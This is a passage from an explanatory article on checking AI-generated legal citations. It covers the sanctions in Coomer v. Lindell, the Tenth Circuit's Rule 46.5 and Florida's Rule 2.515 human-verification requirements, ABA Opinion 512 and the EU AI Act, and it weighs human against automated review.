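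Surveys give weaker evidence because they rely on people's own accounts. In a poll of more than 250 legal professionals, 67% said they had corrected or overridden AI output, according to Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* (2026). They caught some errors, but the poll can't show how many they missed. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, a survey of 380 Indian law students found that those who had encountered invented citations reported checking more often. If seeing invented citations makes people check more, they may check less as better models make obvious inventions rarer. None of these studies measured how often practising lawyers accept a wrong output.

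A lawyer's statement that someone checked a filing also proves little about the quality of the check. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a defamation case in Colorado, the defence filed a brief with nearly thirty defective citations. The lawyers said they had filed an earlier draft by mistake, but the version they said was fully checked contained similar errors, according to Mondaq's *Court Sanctions Attorneys For Submitting Brief With AI-Generated False Citations*. The judge sanctioned two lawyers $3,000 each.

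The Volokh Conspiracy's *$5K Sanctions for Repeated Mis-Citation in Coomer v. Lindell* (2026) reports that a later brief in the same case twice attributed a trial court's decision to the Tenth Circuit and cited the decision for a point it doesn't support. One of the lawyers said he had checked the citations and had used no AI except Westlaw's. The judge doubted that human error alone explained the mistake.

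### What courts require

The Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Colorado and several nearby states, has gone furthest in requiring human checks. Its new Rule 46.5, published in November 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Anyone who signs a filing must then certify that a human independently verified that the cited authorities exist, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that each authority supports the proposition it is cited for. The certification also covers compliance with court rules and ethical obligations, according to Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026). If a filer breaks the rule, the court can treat the affected argument as waived, strike the filing or dismiss the appeal.

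The final text of the 10th Circuit's human fact-check rule, which Baker Botts quotes, gives the certifications "the same force and effect" whether or not the filer used AI. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) describes the rule as covering filings that use AI, a limit that appeared in the September draft. Even a very accurate automated verifier can't satisfy this rule by itself, though a lawyer may use one to find errors before doing the human check.

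Since 15 June 2026, anyone who signs a court filing in Florida represents that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited" (Florida Supreme Court, *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, 2026). The rule concerns the result and prescribes no method of checking. The signer also represents that there are good grounds for the document, but only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The representation about authorities has no such limit.

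Under that wording, a Florida lawyer who cites an invented case has made a false representation, even if she used an excellent verifier that missed it. The court can choose to sanction her after giving her notice and a hearing. The rule also leaves open whether a real case cited for a claim it doesn't support counts as "accurately cited". In a separate order, the Florida Supreme Court barred lower courts from adding their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy.

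The American Bar Association's national ethics opinion, Formal Opinion 512 (2024), is more favourable to tested tools. The amount of checking it requires depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less when earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results" (quoted in Williams). A firm with good evidence for the five premises could cite that passage to defend lighter review. But the opinion can't override a court rule that requires human verification.

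The European Union's AI Act addresses over-reliance by regulating how companies design and supply AI systems. Article 14 requires human oversight of systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and paragraph 4(b) covers automation bias, as *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) explains. The people overseeing such a system must be able to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. The high-risk list includes systems that help judges research and interpret the law, but generally not a law firm's own drafting software. The provision therefore regulates what lawyers file less than the US rules do, but it addresses the risk that a human reviewer will also fail.

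### Should a human have to check everything?

Supporters of mandatory human checking can cite models' poor performance on the hardest checks, such as spotting the wrong-page citations in Verma's experiment. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* argues that a person who reads the authorities can find errors that remain when a filer only asks a chatbot to confirm its answer. A court can also hold a lawyer, but not a model, responsible for a careless check. A lawyer who must check every citation can't use a vendor's impressive test results as an excuse.

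The same article concedes that nobody has shown the rule will improve compliance. Lawyers already had a duty to make reasonable inquiries before filing, and many filed false citations anyway. Williams describes a lawyer who filed hallucinated material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification. The duty is also hard to meet for people without a lawyer, who may not be able to tell whether a decision supports their argument.

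One reason to accept a validated automated check is that people make mistakes when they check citations by hand. The chief executive of Clearbrief told The Daily Record that a brief may contain hundreds of citations and that generative AI can subtly change a number in one of them. Her company sells citation-checking software, so she has an interest in the argument, but code does compare long strings of numbers more consistently than a tired lawyer. Courts make such mistakes too. The Fifth Circuit's 2024 notice that it wouldn't adopt an AI rule cited Rule 6 of the appellate procedure rules instead of Rule 46, though there is no evidence that AI caused the error.

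An automated check should also face the same standard as the human review it would replace. The Los Angeles court missed all six serious defects in the sample of default judgment requests. A verifier that missed a fifth of such defects would be far from perfect, but it would do better than the court did on that sample. Requiring human review after a tool has outperformed it would add cost and might not reduce errors.

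The evidence supports using code for much of the work of confirming that a citation exists and that a quotation matches its source, provided the database is nearly complete and a person handles whatever the code can't find. It is too weak to let a model decide alone whether an authority supports a claim in a court filing, or whether the draft has missed contrary law. For a low-stakes contract search, a validated check with regular sampling is reasonable.

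A direct comparison could change this division of work. Researchers could give the same faulty briefs to lawyers working at their normal pace, to a verifier, and to lawyers using the verifier, and count the missed errors and hours spent. The briefs would need to leave out relevant authorities as well as contain false citations, because a test limited to visible errors would favour reviewers that check only what is on the page.
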